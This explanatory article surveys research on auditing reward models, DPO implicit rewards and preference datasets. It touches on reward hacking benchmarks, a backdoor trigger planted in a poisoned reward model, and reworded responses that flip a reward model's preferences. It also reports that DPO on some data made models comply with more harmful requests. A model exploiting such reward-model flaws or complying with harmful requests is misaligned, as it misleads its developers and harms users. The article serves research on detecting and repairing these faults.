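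The explainer first learned to imitate explanations by GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from OpenAI. It then trained on its own attempts, with explanations that passed both tests as the chosen responses and others as the rejected ones. This second stage used DPO, so the shortcut of skipping a separate reward model helped build a tool for inspecting reward models.

On 300 new response pairs, with three explanations for each, 48.4% of the best explainer's explanations passed both tests, compared with 35.6% for GPT-4o and 21.1% for an older method that chooses from a fixed list of attributes. These figures are for one reward model. Across three reward models, the explainers' pass rates ranged from 38% to 48%. About 25% of explanations would pass if every edit moved the score up or down at random. The training helped, but more than half of the explanations still failed at least one test, so they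 are better treated as hypotheses than as accounts of what the reward model does.

The hypotheses can be more specific than labels like "length bias". From 50 response pairs scored by a reward model called RM-Mistral-7B, the researchers identified six possible biases:

- padding an answer with extra explanation
- polished, expert-sounding language
- repeating the user's context back to them
- adding uses or topics that the user didn't ask about
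- more assertive wording
- precise-sounding statements of uncertainty

The same model may reward both of the last two. An answer might score higher if it changes "can" to "should" in "you can expect around 70% accuracy", but also if it states 80–90% confidence in the figure. A test for overconfidence alone could easily miss this.

He and colleagues then used the biases to repair reward models. They rewrote rejected responses to include a bias, left the chosen responses unchanged, and trained the reward model further on these pairs. RM-Mistral-7B's accuracy on a benchmark of reward hacking rose from 70.2% to 78.7%. However, training on the same amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 76.2%, so most of the gain did not depend on having identified the biases. Targeted training had a clearer advantage on a second benchmark, which tests for biases in judging. It raised accuracy from 69.0%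 to 74.5%, while ordinary data raised it to 70.1%. General judging ability fell by about one point.

### Small edits that reverse a preference

A reward model can also rank two responses correctly and then reverse its preference when someone rewords them. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026), a project at ETH Zürich, tested three kinds of edit on four reward models. The first was paraphrasing. The researchers found the words the score was most sensitive to, asked GPT-4o to reword them without changing the meaning, and repeated this until the preference flipped. The second kind added a warning to the better response and a reassurance to the worse one. The third inserted a backdoor trigger, a word that reversed the preferences of a reward model trained on deliberately poisoned data.

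The paraphrases are the most convincing case, because a warning that a response may be harmful or misleading arguably changes its meaning, and a person might also mark the response down for it. However, the researchers kept rewording until the preference flipped, so their method shows that such paraphrases exist but doesn't measure how often an ordinary rewording would flip the preference.

They then tested whether the model's activations show when an edit has reversed its preference. A small classifier using Skywork's raw activations identified paraphrased pairs from a safety dataset with 50.9% accuracy, about the same as guessing. Using a sparse autoencoder's features, it reached 94.6%. Some of this may reflect writing style, since GPT-4o had reworded only one of the two groups, but the sparse features still separated the groups far better than the raw activations did.

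Repairing the preferences was much harder than detecting the edits. For the same model and dataset, suppressing the features that the edits activated most restored the right preference for 29.5% of the paraphrased pairs, but the model then got 14% of the original pairs wrong, all of which it had previously got right. A correction trained on the features did less damage but restored only 20.5%. Suppressing features worked better against backdoors, restoring about 95% of the poisoned model's preferences on the same dataset, probably because a single trigger word activates a few features strongly, while a paraphrase has many small effects.

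### Switching off a taste for formatting

The most detailed repair so far deals with the formatting bias that made "LOVE" score higher with asterisks. In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) had a language model write 500 answers with Markdown formatting and then remove the formatting without changing the words. They passed both versions through each reward model and looked for sparse autoencoder features that were consistently more active on the formatted version. They then set the ten best candidates to zero whenever the model scored a response, which required no further training of the reward model.

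The test used six reward models, all based on Llama 3.1 with eight billion parameters. The benchmark's comparisons are easy when the correct response is better formatted, normal when both responses have the same formatting, and hard when the incorrect response is better formatted. The table gives the average accuracy across the six models. The last row shows a simpler repair, which subtracts the average difference in activations between formatted and plain text.

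| | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original reward models | 88.1% | 74.2% | 46.2% |
| Ten features set to zero | 83.0% | 73.1% | 53.5% |
| Average difference subtracted | 41.7% | 52.1% | 60.8% |

The repair raised accuracy on the hard comparisons by 7.3 points and lowered it on the normal ones by about one point. It also lowered accuracy on the easy ones by 5.1 points, which is partly a good sign, because formatting had been helping the models reach the right answer for the wrong reason. The simpler repair left the models close to guessing on the normal comparisons, which is good evidence that breaking the activations down into features was worthwhile. But even after the better repair, the models still chose an attractive wrong answer over a plain correct one in slightly less than half of the hard comparisons.

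The features also fit the researchers' description. Most of the strongest candidates were in the first few layers, and one responded to the double asterisks that mark bold text. Transferring the features to another model was riskier. When Sun and colleagues switched off the features found in Skywork in a second model, Tulu, accuracy on the hard comparisons rose from 34% to 62%, but accuracy on the easy ones fell from 92% to 54%. The two models use the same features differently, so an investigator has to examine each reward model separately.

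Another limitation is that the team saved work by using existing autoencoders trained on the base model, which reproduced the reward models' activations well only in the first ten layers. Nadaf found that in a closely related version of Skywork, the preference forms near the end of the network. The existing autoencoders therefore work best on early features such as formatting, and worst where the model combines them into a judgement. Researchers can train new autoencoders on the reward model itself, as the ETH Zürich team did, but this takes more computation and expertise.

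Fein and colleagues divide the failures they found into those that a simple linear change to the activations can fix and those that it can't. They attribute the fixable biases to simple false associations in the training data. Repairing these biases took few labelled examples and did not make the scores worse overall.

### What reward models memorise

Faults like these often start with the preference data. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, investigated what a reward model retains from individual preference pairs. They trained the same one-billion-parameter model 25 times, each time on a different subset of a dataset, so that each pair was included in 20 runs and left out of five. A pair's memorisation score is the average probability that the model gives to the person's choice in the runs that included the pair, minus the average in the runs that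 left it out. If those averages are 0.95 and 0.60, the score is 0.35.

The researchers found that the reward models memorised pairs in which the person had a strong preference, which should be the easy ones. This is close to the opposite of the ideal, in which a reward model learns general rules and memorises only difficult exceptions. The models also learned patterns from how people had assembled the data. For example, one dataset contained responses from 21 language models, and the reward models learned to favour some of those models' styles. For pairs they hadn't seen, the reward models relied heavily on simple cues such as length and whether the response complied with the request, so they had to memorise cases where people preferred a short answer or a refusal.

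These are statistical associations, and Verhoeven and colleagues do not claim to have shown what causes the models' scores. A smaller version of the experiment with a larger model gave similar results. The study required repeated training, which is affordable with small reward models but would be very expensive with a leading company's policy. The researchers suggest repeating it with DPO. Until someone does, it is unclear whether these habits come from training a separate reward model or from the preference data, which DPO also uses.

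### Who has a reward model to examine?

The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit, has openly released reward models, including three of the six that Sun and colleagues repaired, so Christian and colleagues' 2025 statement that no major company or nonprofit laboratory had done so is out of date. But the reward models that leading companies use to train their own products are generally not public, and Nadaf notes that tools that need a model's weights can't be used on them. Anyone who can submit text and see the scores could still search for high-scoring answers or test explanations, but companies would have to provide that access too.

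Keeping a separate reward model therefore mainly benefits the developer and anyone the developer gives access to it. Outsiders learn nothing from a secret one, and studying public reward models is a poor substitute because even models with similar training differ in what they rate as good. In the EloEverything comparison, five of the ten models ranked "Unconditional love" first, while one ranked "Gödel, Escher, Bach" first and another "Sports bra".

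## Can the reward implied by a directly trained model be inspected instead?

A developer who used DPO has no separate reward model to inspect, but can still score any response with the implicit reward, β × log(π(y|x) / ref(y|x)). This requires no further training, only running the response through the trained model and the reference model. The score is often a poor measure of the quality of new text, but it measures exactly how training changed the policy's probability of producing a given response.

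### What the calculation needs

The investigator needs both models' probabilities for text they choose. This is easy when a developer has published both models. *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark of how well reward models handle diverse preferences, scored the DPO version of Tülu 3 this way. Someone who can only chat with a finished product can't do the calculation. When the reference model is unavailable, a common workaround is to set the reference probability to 1 for every response, according to *Reward Auditor* (2025), a paper on testing reward models under realistic changes to their inputs. The score then depends only on the policy's probability, so it favours common phrases, as SimPO's does.

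Implicit rewards are comparable only between responses to the same prompt, because they leave out the term β × log Z(x), which differs from prompt to prompt. In the earlier example with responses A and B, the reference model gave A 20%, and A's implicit reward was about 0.07. If the reference model gives A 80% on a second prompt with the same rewards and β, the best policy gives A about 92%, and A's implicit reward is only about 0.01. The gap between the implicit rewards of A and B is 0.1 on both prompts. Explicit reward models have a similar limitation, since they learn only from comparisons within a prompt.

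The level of the score can also mislead, because a good response can have a negative score even when nothing has gone wrong. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up to the DPO paper, shows that the average implicit reward over responses written by the reference model is −β times a KL divergence, so it becomes negative as soon as the policy changes. Developers often fine-tune the reference model on the chosen responses first, and the scores of those responses should then fall during DPO.

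The gap between two scores is more informative. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026), a paper on auditing preference data, tracked a DPO run on HH-RLHF, a public dataset of human preferences. Late in training, the chosen responses in clean records had an average implicit reward of −0.86, but this was 0.72 higher than the average for the rejected ones. In records whose labels an arbitrator had confirmed as contradictory, the chosen responses averaged 0.22 lower than the rejected ones. Training had moved the policy against those labels, presumably because the rest of the data favored the opposite preference. A developer could use this gap to decide which records to reread first, although these group averages don't show how many good records would also look suspicious.

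### Comparing two models word by word

Nothing in the formula requires DPO to have produced the policy. Under mild conditions, any language model can count as a fine-tuned version of any other, for the reward

r(x,y) = c(x) + β × log(second model's probability / first model's probability)

where c(x) is an unknown constant for each prompt. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, used this to follow up the suspicion that the "LOVE" and "freedom" reward models differed because of their base models, Gemma 2 and Llama 3. Their developer had trained both on the same preference data.

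The team asked ten public reward models 54 versions of the question about the greatest or worst thing ever. They ranked words that psychologists associate with agency (such as "success" and "freedom") or communion (such as "love" and "friendship"). For the greatest thing, agency words ranked higher in the Llama-based models and communion words ranked higher in the Gemma-based ones. For the worst thing, the pattern reversed. The differences were moderate, at about 0.4 standard deviations. The same pattern appeared in the word probabilities of a small Gemma and a small Llama model, before and after instruction tuning, so it existed before any reward model training.

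Preference training only partly removed this gap. Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from the two small models, using identical data and settings. With 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed at first but stopped closing about a third of the way through training. Closing it took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more. Even that many didn't close the gap between Llama or Gemma and a third base model, Alibaba's Qwen.

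The scores of an explicit reward model partly reflect the base model as well as what annotators preferred. The implicit reward of a DPO policy reduces this problem, because anything the reference model already favoured cancels out. The base model can still influence what the policy learns from the comparisons, but its original biases don't appear in the reward as if they came from annotators.

### The junk-token problem

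Christian and colleagues next ranked the 85,517 tokens that Gemma and Llama share by the implicit reward that would turn one model into the other. The raw log-ratio works badly for this. It depends only on the ratio of two probabilities, so a token that neither model would ever write can come out on top. Their solution is to weight the log-ratio by the average of the two probabilities:

score = ½ × (p + q) × (log q − log p)

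Here p is the token's probability under the first model and q its probability under the second. They call this the mixture-weighted log-ratio. Some invented probabilities show what it does:

| Token | p | q | Raw log-ratio | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Freedom" | 10% | 60% | 1.8 | 0.63 |
| A fragment of code | 1 in a trillion | 1 in a billion | 6.9 | 0.000000003 |
| A slur | 1 in a million | 1 in a billion | −6.9 | −0.000003 |

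To check that the score finds real changes, the researchers fine-tuned the small Gemma model to answer questions about the greatest thing ever with ten words such as "obedience", "hierarchy" and "duty", using 50 passes through 360 examples. They compared this "authoritarian" Gemma with the original on nine questions held out from training, using eight candidate scores. When the test used the training chat format, four of the eight, including the weighted score, put all ten words in the top ten. With a different format, the weighted score tied for best with a version that uses only the second model's probability as the weight. The researchers chose the mixture of both models' probabilities because swapping the models only reverses its ranking.

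This is good evidence that the method works on a large change in one-word answers. But fifty passes over ten words is intensive training, and preference training on ordinary conversations would usually have a subtler effect.

In the comparison of the original Gemma and Llama models, "Freedom" had the highest score of any token in the direction of Llama. In the direction of Gemma, the most extreme token was a pair of asterisks, which starts bold text, followed by "Love". The team repeated the comparison for all 21 pairings of seven Llama 3 models (1 to 70 billion parameters) with three Gemma 2 models (2 to 27 billion). "Freedom" scored above "Love" in every pairing, and "Love" was always one of the bottom two tokens. The gap generally grew with the size of either model.

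Meta and Google developed these models separately, so we can't determine from the scores which part of either company's training caused the difference. Someone investigating a DPO model would compare the policy with its own reference model, as in the planted test, and could then attribute the differences to preference training.

The weighting can also hide important penalties, as the last row of the table shows. Some of the most worrying findings in explicit reward models were at the bottom of the ranking, where words for minority groups got very low scores. If DPO taught a policy the same penalty, the weighted score would hide it because neither model was likely to write those words to begin with. The raw log-ratio would show the drop, but in a search of the whole vocabulary the drop would be hard to find among junk tokens. An investigator could use the weighted score to search for unexpected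 results and the raw log-ratio to check a list of words chosen in advance.

Searches can also cover longer responses. Rafailov and colleagues show that an optimal policy's most likely response is also the one with the highest learned reward after the KL penalty. They searched for such responses in a DPO model trained to summarise forum posts, using beam search, which keeps several promising partial responses at each step. With five candidates, the summaries won 10–15% more often than without the search. With more than five, they became extremely long and won less often. Using only the policy, the search revealed a length bias much like those in explicit reward models.

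### Credit for individual words

The implicit reward is a sum over tokens, so it comes with a breakdown. Each token's share is

β × log(the token's probability under the policy / its probability under the reference model)

with both probabilities conditional on the text before it. A standard explicit reward model gives one score for the whole response, which leaves the investigator to work out which words mattered. DPO might therefore have an advantage here.

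In Rafailov and colleagues' example, a forum user who had been offered $38,000 for an entry-level job asked whether to negotiate. The researchers took a correct summary and changed the offer to $250,000 and the job to a management position. The token scores changed at both errors and stayed about the same elsewhere, although the training data compared only whole summaries. The researchers describe this evidence as qualitative.

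The per-token breakdown is also not unique. Adding an amount to one token's reward and subtracting it from the next token's changes neither the predicted preferences nor the best policy, as long as the amount depends only on the text up to that point. The log-ratio is one way to divide the total. At the optimum, it combines a token's own reward with the change that token makes to the reward expected from the rest of the response. A low score on "management" could therefore mean that the word itself has a low reward, or that it lowers the reward expected from what follows.

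Zhao, Wang and Wu (2026), in *Se-DPO*, avoid this problem by treating the log-ratio as a convention, which at least gives the same result every time for a given policy and reference model. They weight each token during training according to the size of its score. Their measurements give reason for caution about reading the scores as explanations. In one run, they compared the 20% of tokens with the most weight early in training with the top 20% at the end. Only about a third of the tokens were in both groups, compared with the fifth expected by chance. The scores also fluctuated most where the reference model was uncertain about the next token. Zhao and colleagues cite earlier work in which punctuation and line breaks got too much credit, and suspect that this happened because the scores were examined too early in training.

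Their method raised the win rate of an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on AlpacaEval 2 from 41% to 51%, but lowered its score on another benchmark, MT-Bench, from 8.2 to 6.9. So the token scores are useful for training by some measures, but this doesn't establish that they identify the words annotators cared about. A better test would be to plant errors in many responses and count how often the lowest scores fall on them.

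### A weaker judge of unfamiliar text

People also use implicit rewards, like explicit reward models, to rank responses that were not in the training data. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, found early on that implicit rewards do this less well. They trained both kinds of reward from the same three language models, on one preference dataset at a time, and tested them on that dataset and five others. The explicit model was more accurate in 52% of the experiments on the training dataset, practically a tie, and in more than 90% of those on the other datasets, where the implicit reward's accuracy dropped by 3% on average and by 7% at most.

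The difference carried over to training. Lin and colleagues used each kind of reward to label new responses for two further rounds of DPO. The policy's length-corrected win rate against GPT-4 rose from 10.1% to 13.9% with the explicit model's labels, but only to 11.1% with labels from the implicit reward. In more recent results on *RMGAP*, four explicit reward models ranked between 62% and 70% of pairs correctly, compared with 55% for the Tülu model's implicit reward. Those models had different training data, however, so the comparison is not controlled.

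*Empirical Studies on the Limitations of Direct Preference Optimization* offers the intuitive explanation that writing a good answer is harder than recognising one, and DPO has to learn the harder task. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, tested this idea using Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network of points that visit each point once and return to the start. Checking a proposed route is easy, but finding one is generally believed to be very hard. The team trained a one-billion-parameter model on 1,000 small networks, each with a correct route as the chosen response and an incorrect one as the rejected response. On new networks, the implicit reward picked the correct route 99.3% of the time and the explicit reward model 98.0%. When the implicit model was used to generate routes, none were correct, even for the networks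 in its training data.

The implicit reward measures the relative change in a response's probability, so a policy can rank answers correctly while remaining very unlikely to write a correct one. Suppose β is 0.1 and correct answers must score at least 0.2 higher than incorrect ones. Razin and colleagues prove that a policy can achieve this while its chance of writing a correct answer grows by a factor of no more than e², or about 7.4. If that chance started at one in a billion, the policy would still almost never write a correct answer, even though it ranks all of them properly. This seems to convincingly refute the idea that implicit rewards rank badly because they must learn to write. It doesn't refute the related argument by Swamy and colleagues about why two-stage training yields better policies, and Razin and colleagues accept that the difficulty of writing may matter there.

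### Why wording matters so much

The explanation that Razin and colleagues prefer comes from following a single training step. Suppose the chosen answer to a question is "yes" and the rejected one is "no", and assume for simplicity that the network's internal activations stay fixed, so that only its final layer learns. For an explicit reward model, the step changes the reward of any other answer in proportion to

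h(other answer) · (h(chosen) − h(rejected))

where h is the list of activations after the whole answer. If "certainly" has activations similar to those of "yes", its reward rises as well, even though the word never appeared in training.

A policy works differently, because its final layer has a separate list of weights for each token. The table shows a made-up example in which the step adds 1 to the raw score of "yes" and subtracts 1 from the raw score of "no". The raw scores of the other two answers don't change, but the probabilities must still add up to 100%.

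| Answer | Probability before | Probability after | After ÷ before |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | 40% | 70% | 1.74 |
| certainly | 30% | 19% | 0.64 |
| no | 20% | 5% | 0.24 |
| nope | 10% | 6% | 0.64 |

"Certainly" has become less likely, although it means the same as the chosen answer. Its probability has fallen by exactly the same factor as that of "nope", so the two have the same implicit reward and the policy can't rank them. More generally, Razin and colleagues prove that if the activations are fixed and every response is a single token, an implicit reward does no better than guessing on pairs of tokens it never saw in training, while an explicit reward model can succeed if its activations are well organised.

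Real training changes the activations too, so the team also ran experiments in which they could change. In the simplest, models learned to favour answers such as "In my view, the answer is yes" over answers such as "My judgement: no". Explicit and implicit rewards both ranked the original answers perfectly. On paraphrases such as "My response would be certainly" and "I lean toward nope", the explicit reward models were still perfect, but the implicit ones were right only about 2% of the time, far worse than guessing. The choice of words may have made the result more extreme, because half of the rejected answers in training began with "My", as did all the paraphrases that expressed agreement. If so, the implicit reward would still be depending on surface wording.

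The larger experiment used six language models with one to eight billion parameters. The researchers trained an explicit and an implicit reward for each model, using the same loss and the same 2,000 comparisons of chat responses. The table gives the average accuracy.

| Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|
| Chat, same dataset | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| Chat, paraphrased | 68.7% | 57.9% |
| Chat, translated into French | 64.5% | 61.6% |
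| Chat, translated into Spanish | 66.2% | 61.2% |
| Mathematics (RewardBench) | 51.3% | 73.7% |
| Mathematics (RewardMATH) | 59.4% | 59.3% |
| Code | 75.4% | 83.0% |

The explicit reward models did better on every version of the chat data. Unlike Lin and colleagues, the team found a large gap even on the original dataset, perhaps partly because they trained their models on so few comparisons. On mathematics and code, where the subject itself was new, the implicit reward did as well as the explicit models in one test and better in two. In one of these three tests, the explicit models were barely better than guessing.

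Training on mathematics instead gave even more lopsided results. Both kinds of reward scored 97% on new problems from the same dataset. On the RewardBench mathematics problems, the explicit models scored 99% and the implicit ones 52%, which is lower than the implicit models scored after training on chat. On code, the implicit models again did better, with 74% against 60%. Razin and colleagues don't know why implicit rewards sometimes do better on new subjects. The finding that implicit rewards do worse on reworded text is well supported, but they don't generalise worse in every case.

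### What a poor ranking means for inspection

A low ranking accuracy tells us that the implicit reward disagrees with people about which response is better. It doesn't make the score wrong about the policy. Putting the implicit reward into the formula for the best policy gives

ref(y|x) × exp(r̂(x,y)/β) = ref(y|x) × π(y|x) / ref(y|x) = π(y|x)

The policy is therefore exactly the best policy for its own implicit reward, given the same reference model and β. This is true no matter how badly training went or which pipeline produced the policy.

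The 2% accuracy on paraphrases reflects a real effect of training, which lowered the probability of the agreeing paraphrases relative to the disagreeing ones. But it would be wrong to conclude that the policy had learned to disagree, because it had also become more likely to write "yes" in the original wording. The score is accurate for each exact string, while investigators usually care about a trait that can appear in thousands of wordings.

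Suppose someone suspects that DPO taught a model to hedge about pumpkins. Comparing the implied rewards of one hedged answer and one blunt one is risky, because the result may depend on whether their phrases resemble the training data. Scoring many versions of each would help. A more direct check is to have the policy and the reference model each write a few hundred answers about pumpkins and count the hedged ones. This covers the different ways the models hedge, in proportion to how often users would see them, and doesn't require access to probabilities.

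Ranking accuracy is also a poor predictor of how well the policy writes. In experiments for *Ultra-DPO* (2026), the implicit reward's accuracy on new preference pairs kept rising as the policy moved away from the reference model, while the policy's win rate rose and then fell. Explicit reward models have a related problem. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) proves that scores on a fixed set of test responses can't show whether trying to remove biases from a reward model will improve the policy. The same modified reward model, with identical test results, can improve the policy with one reference model and make it worse with another.

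The low accuracy matters much more when people want a substitute for human judgement, for instance to label new responses or predict what annotators would think of an unfamiliar answer. The evidence favours an explicit reward model for these uses, at least for ordinary chat. People can also inspect an explicit model before training the policy, whereas the implicit reward forms only as the policy changes, so any fault it reveals is already in the policy.

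## Can the preference data be inspected, whatever the objective?

DPO and RLHF learn from the same preference pairs, so a developer using either method can inspect the pairs for faults and fix them before a reward model or a policy learns them. Being able to inspect the data may be the best reply to the complaint that DPO leaves too little to examine.

Preference datasets are too large for anyone to read in full. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) audited about 260,000 preference pairs from Dolci, the open dataset behind Olmo 3, in *Anatomy of Post-Training*. At one minute per pair, reading them would take one person more than two years of full-time work, and the reader would still have to work out what the chosen responses had in common. Several recent methods try to automate this work.

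### From response pairs to described features

*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) presents WIMHF, a three-step method that looks for preferences without a predefined list of candidates.

An embedding model turns each response into a list of 1,536 numbers, with similar lists for texts of similar meaning. Subtracting one list from the other gives a list that reflects how the two responses differ, but people can't read it. A sparse autoencoder rewrites this difference as 32 features, of which about four are active for a typical pair. A feature's sign shows which response has more of a trait, so a feature for emojis would be positive if response A has more of them and negative if response B does. Using more features mostly produced near-duplicates, because two responses to the same prompt tend to differ in only a few ways.

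Second, a language model reads five pairs with large values for a feature and describes what separates the two responses. Another model applies that description to 300 other pairs, and the researchers keep the feature only if this second model's judgments correlate with the feature's values. On average, about 20 of the 32 features per dataset passed.

Neither step uses the labels, so the result shows which preferences a model could learn from the dataset. If the two responses in a pair always have the same tone, the labels contain no information about which tone people like. In PRISM, whose responses come from 21 language models, pairs often differ in whether the model engages with a sensitive question. In Community Alignment, where one model wrote four deliberately diverse responses to each prompt, pairs differ more in topic and values.

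The third step brings in the labels with a logistic regression for each feature:

P(A preferred) = σ(a + b × feature + c × difference in length)

The regression finds the a, b and c that best fit people's choices. It includes length because annotators often favour longer answers, which would otherwise make anything common in long answers look popular. The researchers scale each feature to have a standard deviation of 1. If b is 0.4 and the other terms are zero, an annotator has a 60% chance of choosing A when A is one standard deviation ahead on the feature.

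### What seven datasets reward

Movva and colleagues analysed preference data from LMArena (a website where visitors compare chatbots by voting), Reddit comments, HH-RLHF, PRISM, Community Alignment, PKU-SafeRLHF and Tülu 3. They left out questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics problems. The table shows some of the features they found and by how many percentage points each changes a response's predicted win rate, with length held constant.

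| Dataset | Feature of the response | Change in win rate |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 |
| HH-RLHF | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
| PRISM | Won't give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 |
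| Reddit | Uses informal language or slang | +7 |

Some of these preferences conflict. HH-RLHF's annotators wanted the model to turn down unethical requests, while LMArena's voters voted against refusals. Developers often mix such datasets, and the standard methods cannot represent the disagreement.

The row on uncertainty is relevant to InstructGPT's hedging about pumpkins. Running WIMHF on its contractors' comparisons would test whether they had rewarded hedging. If they had, a feature for hedging should have a positive effect. In HH-RLHF the effect of expressing uncertainty is negative, which fits earlier work, cited by Movva and colleagues, in which training on that dataset made models overconfident.

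The sustainability result shows why someone still has to read examples. The examples suggested that the sustainability advice was irrelevant to what the user had asked. Hostility to environmentalism is an unlikely explanation, because about 75% of Community Alignment's annotators described themselves as centrist or left-leaning. But a model trained on these labels could learn to avoid sustainability even when it is relevant.

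### How much the features leave out

To see how much of people's preferences the features capture, the researchers compared them with a reward model fine-tuned from a three-billion-parameter Llama model. They measured AUC, the chance that a predictor gives a higher score to a random pair that A won than to a random pair that B won. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. The last column shows the features' improvement over guessing as a share of the reward model's improvement.

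| Dataset | Reward model | 32 features | Share of improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | 0.716 | 0.700 | 93% |
| PRISM | 0.722 | 0.671 | 77% |
| Community Alignment | 0.769 | 0.687 | 70% |
| Reddit | 0.833 | 0.717 | 65% |
| HH-RLHF | 0.789 | 0.587 | 30% |

The average share is 67%, which is impressive for so few features. The result is weak on HH-RLHF, however, where a reward model learns a lot that the description omits. Most of that loss occurs before the autoencoder is applied, since a predictor using all 1,536 embedding differences reaches only 0.647. One likely reason is that the method ignores the prompt, even though a refusal can be right for one request and wrong for another. Adding information about how the prompt and response interact raised the figure to 0.674. Across datasets, the features kept 84% of the embeddings' improvement over guessing.

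The descriptions also partly agree with the reasons people give. Some Community Alignment annotators explained in writing why they chose a response. Of 5,000 such explanations, 60% matched at least one of the pair's four most active features. Four inactive features chosen at random matched 33% of the time, so much of the 60% is coincidence.

### Relabelling the worst pairs

A developer can act on a described feature because it comes with a list of the pairs in which it is strongest. Movva and colleagues took the 1,000 LMArena pairs with the largest values for the refusal feature and swapped the chosen and rejected responses. After they retrained the reward model, its accuracy on the safety questions in RewardBench 2 rose from 8.9% to 46.2% (guessing gives 25%), with no measurable loss on the other subjects.

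This is good evidence that the feature identified pairs that matter. Still, 46% is a poor score for a safety judge, and the experiment tested a reward model without training a policy. The swap also overrode voters' choices. WIMHF can reveal that people voted against refusals, but the developer has to decide whether that is a fault.

### Preferences as written principles

*Inverse Constitutional AI* produces a readable summary more directly. In constitutional AI, a language model judges responses by a list of written principles, called a constitution. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024) reversed this, starting from the judgements and searching for a short list of principles that would reproduce them.

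A language model sees one preference pair at a time, with its label, and proposes principles that would explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output". The algorithm groups similar proposals and keeps one from each group. A language model then applies each remaining principle to the pairs and votes for output A, output B or "not relevant". The algorithm keeps principles that get more choices right than wrong and are relevant to at least 10% of the data, and the best few become the constitution.

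To check a constitution, the researchers give it to a language model and count how often the model's choices on unseen pairs match the original labels. With labels from AlpacaEval, a dataset of general preferences, GPT-4o did about as well with a constitution as without one. This was a weak test because GPT-4o's choices already match most of those labels, so the researchers reversed every label. GPT-4o alone matched 27% of the reversed labels, and a constitution drawn from 65 pairs raised this to 66%. In a run with 324 pairs, the figures were 34% and 61%.

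The principles convey some of the information in the preference labels but lose much of it. Reversing GPT-4o's preferences would have matched about 73% of the reversed labels in the first run. The result also depends on which model applies the constitution, since GPT-3.5-Turbo did no better than chance with the same principles.

Individual principles may be more useful than the complete list. Findeis and colleagues tested suspicious principles on about 13,000 comparisons. "Select the response that is overly lengthy" matched 57% of the relevant choices in Chatbot Arena (LMArena's earlier name) and 58% in PRISM. A principle favoring the response with a numbered list matched 73% of the relevant choices in AlpacaEval, though it applied to only 12% of the pairs.

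Several different constitutions can fit the same labels equally well, so a good fit doesn't show that annotators followed a constitution's principles. Findeis and colleagues also warn that a constitution without harmful principles doesn't prove the data contain no harmful bias. The first limitation matters less for predicting what a model might learn because, as Movva and colleagues point out, a model can pick up a pattern in the labels even if that pattern played no part in people's decisions.

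Movva and colleagues compared WIMHF with Inverse Constitutional AI on five datasets, taking ten features from each method per dataset. Of each method's 50 features, 43 from WIMHF and 28 from Inverse Constitutional AI were statistically significant predictors of the labels. Inverse Constitutional AI missed the LMArena voters' dislike of refusals. Movva and colleagues developed WIMHF themselves, but they also found that each method contributed significant features when they combined the two.

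### Letting people correct the description

People can dispute a summary of their preferences if it is written in words. In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) had a language model list reasons for choosing each of two options, condense the reasons into 10 or 15 named dimensions, and score options on each dimension. They then matched every dimension to a direction in an embedding, so that a preference model could learn one weight per dimension.

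About 900 participants each made 20 choices, half between responses to moral dilemmas and half between films. The model's predictions were more accurate when it was limited to the named dimensions than when it was limited to the same number of random directions, by 8.1 percentage points on dilemmas and 6.8 on films. The named dimensions also did at least as well as the directions along which the options varied most. At least in these two domains, making the model readable did not reduce its accuracy compared with other models of that size.

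After each choice, some participants could also remove inferences they disagreed with. This added another 4.5 points on dilemmas but nothing on films, even though participants clearly preferred the resulting summary of their film tastes. People's approval of an explanation is therefore weak evidence that it predicts their choices.

The method worked least well on language models' responses, which are the data that matter most here. Fifteen dimensions covered only 6% of the variation among them, compared with 15–17% for dilemmas, films and wines. The responses differ in more ways than a short list of named dimensions can easily cover.

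### Does an audit predict what DPO will teach?

The methods so far describe the labels. Bhalla and colleagues also checked whether such a description predicts how the policy changes. They froze an eight-billion-parameter Llama model after supervised fine-tuning and trained a sparse autoencoder on its activations. Then they ran the Dolci pairs through the model and recorded which features were more active on the chosen response than on the rejected one.

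The audit grouped related features, and grouped preference pairs with similar content. For each combination of feature group and pair group, it compared the gap in feature activation between chosen and rejected responses inside the pair group with the gap in the rest of the dataset. This comparison is necessary because chosen responses may activate more features throughout the dataset, for example by being longer. A second version grouped pairs by prompt instead, to find lessons that apply only to certain requests.

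The team then trained the model with DPO and compared its responses to Dolci prompts before and after training. The general audit's predictions explained about 90% of the variation in how much the features changed (R² = 0.9). The prompt-specific audit's predictions explained 58%, perhaps because many of its groups made up only about 0.1% of the data. This is the strongest evidence that developers can learn from the data what a DPO policy will pick up. But the prompts came from the training dataset, and the team used the same features to predict and measure the changes, so the test doesn't cover behaviour on very different requests.

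Some of Dolci's chosen responses complied with unsafe requests, which led to the prediction that DPO would make the model comply with more harmful requests. It did on standard benchmarks, and the same happened to three other Llama and Olmo models, the largest with 70 billion parameters. DPO on Dolci also made the models refuse fewer harmless requests, including ones that only look dangerous.

### Changing what the pairs teach

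Filtering is the simplest remedy: delete the pairs whose labels the unwanted concept explains. Another is reward shaping, which subtracts λ × s from a response's reward, where s measures how strongly the response shows the concept and λ sets the size of the correction. In DPO, this means adding the concept's share to the gap between the two implicit rewards:

loss = −log σ(r̂(x, chosen) − r̂(x, rejected) + λ × (s(chosen) − s(rejected)))

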